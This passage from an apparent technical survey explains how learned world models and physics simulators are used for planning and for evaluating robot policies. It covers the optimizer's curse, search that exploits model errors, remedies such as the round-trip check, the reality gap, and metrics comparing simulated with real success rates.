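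The training videos were generated from an equation, with a plain background and a fixed camera, so they were much cleaner than most real footage. Wan also produced correctly timed swings from a photograph of a real lamp, but the researchers compared these with the equation, not with footage of the lamp in an earthquake.

### How much the law matters

A model that has learned the wrong laws is risky to use for testing new ideas, because the recordings it learned from don't include them, and good results on familiar cases are weak evidence about new ones. Li and colleagues trained two smaller models from scratch on the same lamp videos, and on familiar kinds of cases the models' errors were about half as large as Wan's. But when the researchers hung three lamps from the ceiling, both models merged them into one in the middle, where every training video had its lamp. Wan kept all three, and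 each swung at its own rate.

Many decisions don't require the right physical law. Kepler's ellipses were accurate enough for pointing a telescope, and engineers get useful answers from physics engines whose rules are false in detail, such as friction that depends on direction. Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on the board game Othello by having them reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal next moves were frequently the same as on the real board. In those cases, the reconstructed board is good enough for choosing a legal move, but not for counting who is winning.

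The choice between a learned model and a physics engine should depend on how the candidate plan or design differs from the recordings. Suppose the filmed catapult threw tennis balls at 9 to 11 metres per second. A learned model could help choose a speed within that range even if nothing inside it corresponds to gravity. For a steel ball or an arm twice as long, an engine is safer, because its user can change the mass or the length and the laws still apply.

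An engineer can also test how well a learned model predicts outside the range of its training data. Li and colleagues trained Wan on lamps with effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, then tested it on lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. The swings it generated matched the new lengths with a typical error of at most 6.3 percent. For the catapult, the engineer could leave the longest arms out of the training data and check the model's predictions for them. If those are accurate, the model is probably reliable for an arm slightly longer than any in the recordings. The check wouldn't justify trusting the model on a catapult with a sling, which a planner that searches widely may well propose.

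## When the search finds the model's errors

A planner that tests thousands of catapult designs in an imperfect model and keeps the one that scores highest will probably keep one whose score is too high. Researchers call this model exploitation. A model accurate enough to check one design can therefore still be unreliable for choosing among thousands.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when a model's estimates are right on average. Suppose that 300 catapults all throw the ball 1 metre short of the centre of a bin half a metre wide, and that a model predicts each landing point with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 20 centimetres. The prediction for any one catapult is right on average, but the best of the 300 predictions will be only about 42 centimetres short. With 9,000 such catapults, the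 best prediction will be about 24 centimetres short, which is inside the bin, even though every catapult misses it.

If *N* candidates are equally good and their errors follow independent bell curves with standard deviation *s*, the model overrates the winner on average by at most

*s*√(2 ln *N*).

This limit is 3.4*s* for 300 candidates and 4.3*s* for 9,000, while the exact averages are about 2.9*s* and 3.8*s*. To derive it, let *M* be the largest of the *N* errors and *t* any positive number. The quantity e^(*tM*) is less than the sum of e^(*t* × error) over all the candidates, and for a bell curve each term of that sum averages e^(*t*²*s*²/2). Since e raised to an average is never more than the average of e raised to each value,

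e^(*t* × average *M*) ≤ *N* e^(*t*²*s*²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives average *M* ≤ (ln *N*)/*t* + *ts*²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *N*)/*s*, where it equals *s*√(2 ln *N*).

The curse doesn't depend on bell curves or equally good candidates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner with the truly best candidate. The winner's estimate is at least as high, because it won, and its true value is no higher. The model therefore overrates the winner by at least as much as it overrates the truly best candidate. Since the overestimate for the truly best candidate averages zero, the overestimate for the winner averages at least zero.

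The effect is smaller when the candidates really differ. With three equally good candidates, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85*s* on average. If their true values are *s* apart, this falls to 0.54*s*, and if they are 3*s* apart, to 0.07*s*, according to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). Their original paper gave 0.22*s* for candidates *s* apart because of a mistake in its simulation. An error that adds the same amount to every score also matters less, because it doesn't change which candidate wins.

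Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate towards what one would have expected before running the model. If the candidates' true values vary around an average *m* with standard deviation *r*, then

corrected estimate = *m* + (estimate − *m*) × *r*²/(*r*² + *s*²).

If *r* and *s* are both 20 centimetres and *m* is 1 metre short, the correction changes a prediction of 24 centimetres short to 62 centimetres short. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to know *m*, *r* and *s*. And if they are the same for every candidate, the correction lowers the winner's score but doesn't change which candidate wins.

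Random sampling causes the same problem. If 300 catapults each hit the bin in 79 percent of throws and a designer simulates 100 throws with each, the highest-scoring one will seem to hit about 90 percent of the time. Simulating another 10,000 throws with that catapult will correct the estimate, because the new throws have new random errors, but it won't correct a flaw in the model, which affects every simulated throw in the same way.

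### Bugs in hand-written engines

An engine's errors are often large for a few strange designs and small for the rest. A search can find the strange ones even if no engineer would propose them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who used evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring designs and makes random changes to copies of them.

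In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His physics engine used the explicit Euler method, which adds energy to anything that swings, as it did to the pendulum. The errors were small in ordinary movements, but a part that oscillates ten times as fast gains about a hundred times as much energy per step, so some creatures swam at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Others shot into the air by knocking two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug in the collision code.

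A later simulator of soft robots saved time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the engine pushed them out. This added energy that had no physical source, and the robots used it to vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on the ground, required larger robots and changed how the program chose the time step.

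In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a ship. The search found nearly perfect solutions almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number wrapped round to zero and the program scored it as a perfectly gentle landing. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search's solution broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

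In these cases the simulated physics was wrong, unlike cases in which a design exploits a loophole in the goal. Lehman and colleagues point out that such searches are also a good way to find bugs. But these bugs were easy to notice because the results were absurd or suspiciously good. A flaw that made one kind of catapult throw 10 percent too far could easily go unnoticed until somebody built the catapult.

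### The cross-entropy method

Planners that use world models often search with the cross-entropy method. It grew out of a 1997 algorithm for estimating the probabilities of very rare events, as de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, explain. The method alternates between drawing random candidates and changing the way it draws them, so that the next batch resembles the best of the last. The version in *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a small world model known as LeWM, works roughly like this, here with common settings:

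```
for each action in the plan, start a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1
repeat 30 times:
    draw 300 plans from the bell curves
    run each plan in the world model
    cost ← squared distance from the predicted end state to the goal
    keep the 30 plans with the lowest cost
    set each bell curve to the mean and spread of those 30 plans
return the plan made of the final means
```

For a catapult that throws at 45 degrees towards a bin 10 metres away, the plan could be a single number, the launch speed. Suppose the first batch contains speeds of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 metres per second. Without air resistance, the balls land 6.5, 8.3, 10.2, 12.3 and 14.7 metres away. The balls thrown at 9 and 10 land closest to the bin, so the next batch comes from a bell curve with a mean of 9.5 and a spread of 0.5. The correct speed, 9.9, is only 0.4 above that mean.

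With the settings above, the planner runs 9,000 rollouts for one plan. The optimizer's curse applies only roughly, because later batches depend on earlier scores. This dependence can make the problem worse. If the best-scoring plans in one batch score well because of the same model error, the planner draws more plans like them in the next batch.

### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of the search. They ran each plan in the simulator that defines the task, so "real" outcomes here are the simulator's, not a physical robot's. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. The name comes from adversarial examples, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks adjusted until an image classifier labels it a cat with 99 percent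 confidence.

In a task called Wall, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. With the world model DINO-WM, the plan succeeded on 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. After 10 rounds, on average 85 percent of the predicted difference in cost between two candidate plans was real. After 20 rounds, only 44 percent was, so the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

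In Chen's earlier experiment, a longer search spoiled the result in one scene out of eight. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and counted the problems that the planner solved at some round and then lost. Seven combinations lost 14 to 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 percent. The seven included three world models and two planners, the cross-entropy method and MPPI, which averages the sampled plans and gives more weight to plans that score better. DINO-WM lost 52 percent on Wall with the cross-entropy method but none on the block-pushing task PushT, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another.

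The model's own output didn't show which plans would fail. When a failing plan on Wall was paired with a successful one, the failing plan had the worse predicted cost 51 percent of the time, which is about what guessing would achieve. Scores that measured how unusual the predicted states looked did little better, at 63 percent or less. The search had selected plans whose predicted end looked like success, and nearly all of those ends were as close to the training data as real images were.

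Much of the trouble on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action changed the agent's position, and the search chose actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model with corrected positions, success rose from 39 to 82 percent and the share of lost problems fell from 52 to 5 percent. The most striking result was therefore partly due to bad data, though the model's error on held-out data, the usual check for a learned model, had looked normal. On Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the planner lost 16 percent of its solved problems even though almost all its actions were in the normal range.

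### Reading the actions back

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose the round-trip check, which compares a plan's actions with the movement that the model predicts. They trained a small network on recorded data to infer the action that led from one state to the next. For each candidate plan, the network infers the actions from the predicted states. If the plan includes a push of 4 units but the network infers a push of 2, the plan gets a penalty.

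The world models in these tests predict only one state for every five actions, and this limits what the network can recover. Moving right by 3 units and then left by 1 ends in the same place as moving right by 2, so the two states reveal only the total movement. The check therefore compares totals:

new cost = predicted cost + *k* × average of (planned total − total read back)²,

where *k* sets the strength of the penalty.

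With the check, success on Wall rose from 39 to 76 percent without corrected labels, and on Cube from 64 to 79 percent. The highest final score was 94 percent, up from 56, for MPPI on Wall with a third world model, JEPA-WM. On Reacher, in which an arm turns its joints to reach a target, success rose only from 37 to 41 percent, perhaps because turning forces don't simply add up as movements do.

The check isn't worth adding everywhere. On the six combinations that rarely lost a solved problem, it brought no significant gain, and five of the six scores were lower with it, one falling from 67 to 52 percent. Tian and colleagues suggest first running the planner on about 50 problems and carrying out the plan from each round, to see whether the planner needs repair. For a catapult, this would mean building the design the search chose and some of those it passed over.

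### Was the good plan never tried, or ranked too low?

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separate the two kinds of failure with problems that have a known solution. For example, they take part of an expert's demonstration and use its last image as the goal, so the expert's actions are a solution. When the planner fails, they run those actions through the same world model and compare the costs:

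```
if cost(known solution) < cost(every candidate the planner tried):
    search failure: the planner would have chosen it, but never tried it
otherwise:
    scoring failure: the model rates a candidate at least as highly as a real solution
```

On PushT, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. The known solution reached the goal exactly, so its real cost was 0, but the model predicted a cost of 0.58 for it and about 0.32 for the plans the planner chose.

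On Metaworld, the problem lay in the model's predictions rather than the cost formula. When Jia and colleagues applied the formula to the images the plans actually produced, a random success had a lower cost than a random failure 94 percent of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions, this fell to 54 percent. In a separate test, they gave DINO-WM 30 excerpts from demonstrations to choose from. At least one excerpt would have worked in 95 percent of the tasks, but the one the model ranked first worked in only 50 percent, compared with 45 percent for a random choice.

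More search should help with search failures, because it may reach the missing plan, but with scoring failures it mostly gives the planner more overrated plans to choose from. The table shows how many tasks the planner solved when Jia and colleagues gave it four times as many candidates.

| Task | World model | Usual search | Four times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, 96 tasks | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
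| PushT, 96 tasks | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld, 112 tasks | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld, 112 tasks | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

The DINO-WM results fit this explanation, but the JEPA-WM results don't clearly support it, because JEPA-WM gained more on Metaworld, though that could be chance. Comparing predicted and real costs gives better evidence. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered DINO-WM's predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but tasks with a bigger drop in predicted cost didn't tend to have a bigger drop in real cost. On PushT, the two drops did tend to increase together, again more clearly for DINO-WM.

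The kind of failure depends on the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's prediction network for PushT at lower precision, which made it less accurate, scoring failures rose from 22 to 80 percent of the total. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) found a scoring problem on the same task with a much smaller model. When an exact simulator scored the plans, the block covered 12.2 percentage points more of its target. Using the simulator to improve the proposed plans, rather than to score them, made no detectable difference.

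Jia and colleagues examined 25 failures on Wall, and 19 were search failures. This is compatible with the adversarial plans that Tian and colleagues found there, because the model may score a bad plan above a good one from an earlier round and still score a route through the door that the planner never tried above both.

Demonstrations can help with either problem, but in different ways. On PushT, starting the search from similar demonstrations solved about 80 of 96 tasks, while averaging the 30 most similar ones without using the model solved 44. On new Metaworld tasks, averaging did better, solving 127 of 168 while the search solved about 100. On Wall, averaging solved only 3 of 64 tasks because the demonstrations went through the door at different times. Averaging also depended on knowing where the robot's hand should end up, and without that information it solved only 13 of the 168 Metaworld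 tasks.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares remedies on the Wall task, using Tian and colleagues' results for DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method.

| Remedy | Success (%) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | None |
| Three times as many candidates | 45 | Three times as many rollouts |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52 | Almost none |
| Stop the search early | 56 | Test problems to choose when to stop |
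| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61 | Four more models to train, and five predictions per candidate |
| Round-trip check | 76 | A few minutes of training and 0.2% more planning time |
| Correct the labels and retrain | 82 | Somebody has to find the mistake |

Limiting the actions is the simplest way to keep a search near familiar situations. It works if the model goes wrong only for extreme actions, but a sequence of ordinary actions can also lead to an unfamiliar situation. For a catapult, a limit would rule out an arm longer than any in the training data, but might not rule out an unusual combination of arm, band and stop. On Cube, the limit lowered success slightly.

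An ensemble, a group of separately trained models, works by averaging out errors that the models don't share. If their errors were independent, averaging three models would reduce the typical error by about 42 percent, because the error is divided by the square root of the number of models. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* that models trained the same way from different random starts shared at least 72 percent of the error that affects the choice of plan. Their three-model ensemble raised success on PushT from 89.6 to 92.0 percent, while a single model with three times as many candidate plans scored 89.3 percent. In another task, planning took 74 seconds with three models instead of 24 with one. Training the models by different methods made their errors more varied, which probably made the ensemble more useful.

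Testing fewer candidates reduces the optimizer's curse. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a network to improve a plan step by step, so planning takes 9 rollouts per decision instead of 9,000. The network matched or beat the other planners on most of the paper's tests. However, it practises in the same world model, so training could also teach it to exploit the model's errors.

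Shorter plans give the model's errors less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real order is the reverse. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, but that a milder form of non-exploitability holds for plans up to a certain "safe horizon". In Jia and colleagues' tests, doubling the distance to the goal turned half of DINO-WM's PushT failures into scoring failures. A plan can also be too short. A simulated catapult throw, for example, has to last until the ball lands. In Metaworld's usual set-up, the goal is 100 steps away and a plan covers only about 30, so no plan can reach the goal and the distance to it is a poor way to rank plans.

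Replanning means carrying out part or all of a plan, observing the result and planning again from there. On Wall, with the search stopped after 10 rounds, the first plan solved 54 percent of problems, and a second raised the total to 88 percent. On Cube, replanning raised success from 64 to 70 percent, and adding the round-trip check raised it further, to 81 percent. Each replan requires another search, and replanning works only if the first mistake can be undone. With the catapult, for example, a robot can replan after a miss but not while the ball is in flight.

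Retraining is meant to correct the model where the search goes wrong. A planner tries many bad actions, but experts' demonstrations contain few, so a model trained only on demonstrations has little data on them. Pandya added small random changes to demonstrated actions, ran about 6,000 of the resulting sequences in an exact simulator and trained the model on the outcomes as well. With a planner that started each search from an imitation policy, the share of the target that the block covered rose from 44 to 78 percent. A policy that imitated the demonstrations without searching covered the same share, but it completed the task in 23 percent of trials, compared with 33 percent for the planner. The model still overrated the plans the search chose, predicting 10.9 pixels of progress on average when the plans achieved 1.2.

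Lu and colleagues instead retrained existing models on plans that their planners had proposed and the simulator had carried out. Including those plans in the training data made no detectable difference to the quality of the chosen plans in any of the six comparisons. Pandya's original model may have had more to gain, because it had been trained only on demonstrations. Retraining can also improve predictions without improving the choice of plan. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it lowered the prediction error by 23 percent on both PushT and Cube, but the chosen plans were clearly better only on PushT. On Cube, it mostly removed errors that had affected all the candidates alike. An engineer who retrains a catapult model should therefore check whether it now ranks real catapults correctly, as well as whether its average error has fallen.

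## How well simulated success predicts real success

A catapult that hits the bin in 86 percent of simulated throws may hit it less often once built. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for its cause, the differences between the simulated and real environments. They point out that the results can match even when the environments don't. For example, a simulator without air predicts the throw of a steel ball well, and a robot that corrects its aim after every miss can compensate for a simulator's error in drag.

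### Where the gap comes from

The simplest cause of a mismatch between simulated and real results is a wrong value in the model. Friction and stiffness are hard to measure, and both can change over time. For example, sunlight changes the stiffness of an elastic band.

A second cause is that simulators leave out some physics. Most robot simulators treat a robot's arm as rigid, while a real one bends and vibrates under load. Few simulators include the battery, whose voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of current, so the real robot has less force available when it needs the most. Gears also wear, and motors behave differently when they are hot.

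Sensors cause errors too. Many simulators add the same amount of random noise to every measurement, but a real depth camera is less accurate at long range and loses data at the edges of objects. Delay also causes errors. Simulated motors usually respond at once, but real motors take time, and the electronics and software between a policy and its motors add more delay. If an arm moves at 1 metre per second and the total delay is 50 milliseconds, the policy is always reacting to a position 5 centimetres behind the arm's current one.

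*Physical AI* (2026) adds two causes that are easier to overlook. The simulated tests may not cover the objects and starting positions that the robot will meet, and the goal test may accept a result that wouldn't count as success in reality, such as a peg that reaches the right depth but would not hold. Different causes need different fixes, so the paper advises finding the cause before changing anything. For example, if a real catapult misses, its designer could film the launch. If the launch speed matches the simulation, that would suggest the error is in the flight, and adjusting the elastic band's stiffness would be a mistake.

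### A circuit and a radio

Two devices from the early years of evolutionary hardware design show how much a simulator can leave out. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the first, a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Adrian Thompson designed it by evolutionary search, testing every candidate on a real chip whose connections software could rearrange. The circuit could use up to 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock.

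Thompson's evolutionary search found a working circuit that used only about a third of the available cells. A few of these had no wired path to the output, but the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They must have affected the other cells by another route, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit also worked less well on a different part of the same chip, or at temperatures outside the range in which it had evolved.

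An ordinary simulator of digital circuits would probably have rejected this design, because it treats each cell as a switch that affects only the cells wired to it. The reality gap can therefore make a simulator reject good designs as well as accept bad ones, and nobody discovers a wrong rejection unless they build the design anyway.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described the second device in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave, from transistors on a real board. One of the successful circuits was a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial, instead of producing its own wave. A designer simulating an oscillator would have had no reason to include the computers in the room. But the physical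 test was misleading too, since the circuit would have failed in a room without them.

### Fitting the simulator, or varying it

Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by parameter fitting, also called system identification. They measure how the real device behaves, then adjust the simulator's parameters until the simulation matches. Aljalbout and colleagues report that this has repeatedly proved crucial for walking robots, drones and robot arms.

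Fitting assumes that the simulator's equations are right and only the numbers are wrong. Suppose an engineer's simulator leaves out air resistance. The engineer films the smaller catapult throwing a tennis ball 8.7 metres. The ball actually left the arm at 9.9 metres per second, but without air resistance a launch at 9.24 would carry it the same distance, so the engineer lowers the band's stiffness in the simulator until it gives that speed. The simulator now reproduces the throw exactly. For a pull that stores twice the energy, however, it predicts twice the distance, 17.4 metres, while the real ball would land about 15.5 metres away. The wrong stiffness made up for the missing drag only in the first throw.

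When the equations are wrong, engineers can train a neural network to predict the simulator's remaining error and use that prediction to correct the simulator's output. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a network that corrects the simulated air forces on fast drones. Engineers need to train such a network on real measurements from conditions like those in which they will use it.

Domain randomization trains or tests a candidate in many versions of the simulator with different settings, instead of looking for the right ones. One version might have a drag coefficient of 0.4 and another 0.7, and friction, delay, lighting and the colour of the bin might also vary. The assumption is that a candidate that copes with all these versions will also cope with the real world.

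Randomizing the simulator's parameters also assumes that one candidate can do well across the whole range. Between drag coefficients of 0.4 and 0.7, the landing point of a tennis ball moves by more than half a metre, the width of the smaller catapult's bin, so no single launch speed works for every value. Making the range wider than necessary can therefore rule out a simple design that would have worked. A policy that adjusts the second throw based on the first could succeed throughout the range. The method varies only what is already in the simulator, so randomizing the resistance of every wire in a model of Bird and Layzell's circuit would not have added the nearby computers.

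The same average success rate across versions of the simulation can correspond to different real results. A catapult that succeeds in 80 percent of randomized rollouts might hit the bin in 80 percent of real throws. Or it might hit every time in four versions out of five and never in the fifth, in which case the real catapult will either always work or never work, depending on which version is closest to reality. The success rate in each version shows which is the case.

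### Running a policy inside a video model

Robot policies provide the best measurements of the gap, because researchers can run the same policy hundreds of times both in simulation and on a real robot. Several recent studies have done this with world models that generate video. A rollout goes roughly like this:

```
show the policy a real photograph of the scene and an instruction
repeat until time runs out:
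    the policy chooses its next few actions
    the world model generates the images that would follow
    show those images to the policy
ask a judge whether the robot completed the task
```

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used an early version of this method in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained one world model on recordings from many robots and tasks, reasoning that all robots are subject to the same physical laws.

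The simulation has to give the policy the same information a real robot would. Many policies use several cameras, so an object such as a cup has to appear in matching places across the views. Some policies also need the robot's joint angles. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a world model that predicts the robot's joint positions along with the video. A simpler system might assume that the arm always reaches the commanded position, which would be wrong whenever something blocked it.

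### Correlation, rank violation and bias

To compare simulated and real success rates, most studies use the Pearson correlation. If policy *i* has a real success rate *x*ᵢ and a simulated one *y*ᵢ, and the averages are *x̄* and *ȳ*, then

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²).

The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on any rising straight line, and about 0 if the two rates have no linear relation. A simulator that adds 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate still has a correlation of 1, even though a policy that fails 70 percent of the time seems to fail only half the time. This constant error, called bias, has to be measured separately, for example as the average of *y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ.

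A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, shows how well the simulator ranks policies. Each policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. The measure is the average of these violations, so 0 is perfect. Suppose three policies really succeed 80, 70 and 30 percent of the time. If the simulator swaps the first two, the violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the average is 0.07. If it swaps the last two, they are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, and the average is 0.27. Swapping two similar policies raises the measure only slightly, which makes sense because choosing the wrong one lowers real success only slightly. A constant bias in the simulated success rates doesn't affect this measure either.

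Most of these studies compare only a few policies, so their correlations are less precise than they look. To find an interval for a correlation based on *n* policies, one calculates

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converts the two results back into correlations. With six policies and *r* = 0.983, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. The formula assumes that the policies are like a random sample from some larger group, and researchers usually test whichever ones they have.

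The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. If the real success rates have a standard deviation *s* and the simulator adds independent errors with standard deviation *e*, the correlation is about *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²). With *e* at 5 points, the correlation is 0.98 for policies that range from very poor to excellent (*s* = 25 points) but 0.71 for similar policies (*s* = 5 points), even though the simulator is equally accurate. Most published correlations come from groups more like the first, whereas someone deciding whether this week's policy is better than last week's is comparing similar policies.

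### What the comparisons found

The highest correlation comes from RoboWorld, in which GPT-4o scores each simulated rollout from 0 to 5. Jeon and colleagues took eight policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of policies on real robots, and started each rollout from the first images of a real RoboArena trial. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. With eight policies, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.94 to 0.998. When GPT-4o could answer only yes or no, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

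The same researchers presented this work at the ICML conference as *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, which calls the system WorldArena. The method and both correlations are identical, and the number of rollouts is 4,188 instead of 4,186, so both versions report the same result. An unrelated benchmark for the quality of generated video is also called WorldArena.

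The video company Runway tested its own world model on eight RoboArena policies. About ten people, rather than a language model, rated each of the 1,450 rollouts. Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.95 with RoboArena, so a high correlation doesn't seem to depend on using GPT-4o as the judge.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports the most thorough comparison with real robots, with more than 1,600 physical trials. The Google team adapted the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box. People judged the 8-second rollouts. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones, so they would have been a poor guide to how often a policy would fail.

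The team also used an image editor to change the scenes, then rebuilt the changed scenes with real objects. The simulator correctly predicted that the best policy would cope well with extra soft toys on the table, less well with a coloured cloth, and worst with an unfamiliar object to pick up. The correlation was 0.86, but this means little by itself because the team tested so few kinds of change. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana. In other edited scenes, the simulated robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The real robot did both when the team set up the scenes with props.

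WorldGym (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the later version of Quevedo, Liang and Yang's system, did less well. Its simulations started from the first frames of real robot recordings, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.78 with real ones, according to Paper Notes' summary of the paper.

ProWorld's simulated success had a correlation of 0.95 with real success, while two other world models scored 0.33 and 0.67 on the same test. But the 12 data points came from three policies on four tasks, and some tasks are harder for every policy. A model that predicted task difficulty but not the differences between policies might still get a high correlation. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) has a similar problem in its rerun of the WorldGym test. It calculates one correlation over each policy's 17 tasks and another over all 51 combinations of policy and task, and task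 difficulty can raise both. Comparing the policies within each task would show whether a model helps in choosing a policy.

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which properties make a world model good at predicting a real robot's results. They collected 324,000 pieces of generated video from more than 100 teams in a competition, which amounts to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 full episodes of 20 to 30 pieces each. Three people scored each episode on whether its outcome matched the real robot's attempt and whether the motion looked right. The models that agreed best with reality were those that kept following the robot's actions accurately over a long rollout, and these weren't always the ones with the most realistic pictures.

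### Simulators built from real scenes

A physics engine can also test policies trained on real images, if the simulated scene looks and behaves like the real one. SIMPLER, which introduced the rank-violation measure in 2024, tested such policies in scenes built and tuned by hand. The Gemini Robotics Team writes that matching the appearance of a real scene can take months.

Newer systems build much of the simulation automatically. *SimFoundry* (2026) turns a video of a scene into three-dimensional objects, each with a size and a position, and puts them in a physics engine. *SceneRig* (2026) needs only one image. In a test by SceneRig's developers, with ten combinations of policy and task, the rank violation was 0.04 for SceneRig and 0.11 for SimFoundry. SimFoundry doesn't reconstruct the table, so the developers used SceneRig's table for both.

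These rank violations can't be compared with those of the video models because the policies and tasks were different. With either approach, a more realistic picture doesn't guarantee a better test. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) points out that nobody has validated a measure of picture quality for predicting which reconstructed scenes will rank policies correctly.

SceneRig's developers also checked whether each simulated attempt had the same outcome as the real attempt from the same starting position. This is a stricter test than comparing success rates. If a policy succeeds half the time both in simulation and in reality, the success rates match, but the simulator could still be wrong about every attempt.

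### Missed grasps that become successes

Video models can show a failed grasp as a success, which makes bad policies look better than they are. For example, a robot's gripper closes beside a cup, but the cup rises anyway in the generated video. Most robot recordings in the training data are demonstrations by people who know how to do the task, so a closing gripper is nearly always followed by a rising object.

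The effect is clear in ProWorld's results. Before Wang and colleagues added failures to the training data, the line that best fitted the success rates, in percent, was

simulated = 0.76 × real + 18.4.

A policy that never succeeded on the real robot would therefore seem to succeed about 18 percent of the time. They then added 71 hours of data from a physics engine that included many failed attempts, to a total of about 6,500 hours. The line became

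simulated = 0.82 × real + 10.5.

This removed nearly half of the inflation for the worst policies but didn't help the best ones. For a policy with a real success rate of 90 percent, the first line gives 87 percent and the second 84. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, which could easily be chance with 12 data points, so a study that reported the correlation alone would have missed most of the improvement.

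*Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models* (Tseng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding recordings of policies at work, including their failures, to a training set of successful demonstrations. The reference was a physics simulator instead of a real robot, and the policies tested were not the ones in the recordings.

| Task | Correlation, demonstrations only | Correlation, with policy recordings | Rank violation, demonstrations only | Rank violation, with policy recordings |
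|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Move a can | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The correlation improved most on the two hardest tasks, where a small error in the grip makes the attempt fail. On the easiest task, the correlation barely changed but the rank violation almost disappeared, so both measures are worth reporting.

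Recording failures on real robots is slow and can break things. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by shifting the end point of recorded movements so that the gripper would often miss. Nobody knew exactly what should happen next, but people could still recognise an impossible result, such as a cup that rises without being held. The researchers trained a vision-language model on people's labels for about 45,000 videos, then used its scores as a reward for the world model. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method that also changes when the gripper opens and closes.

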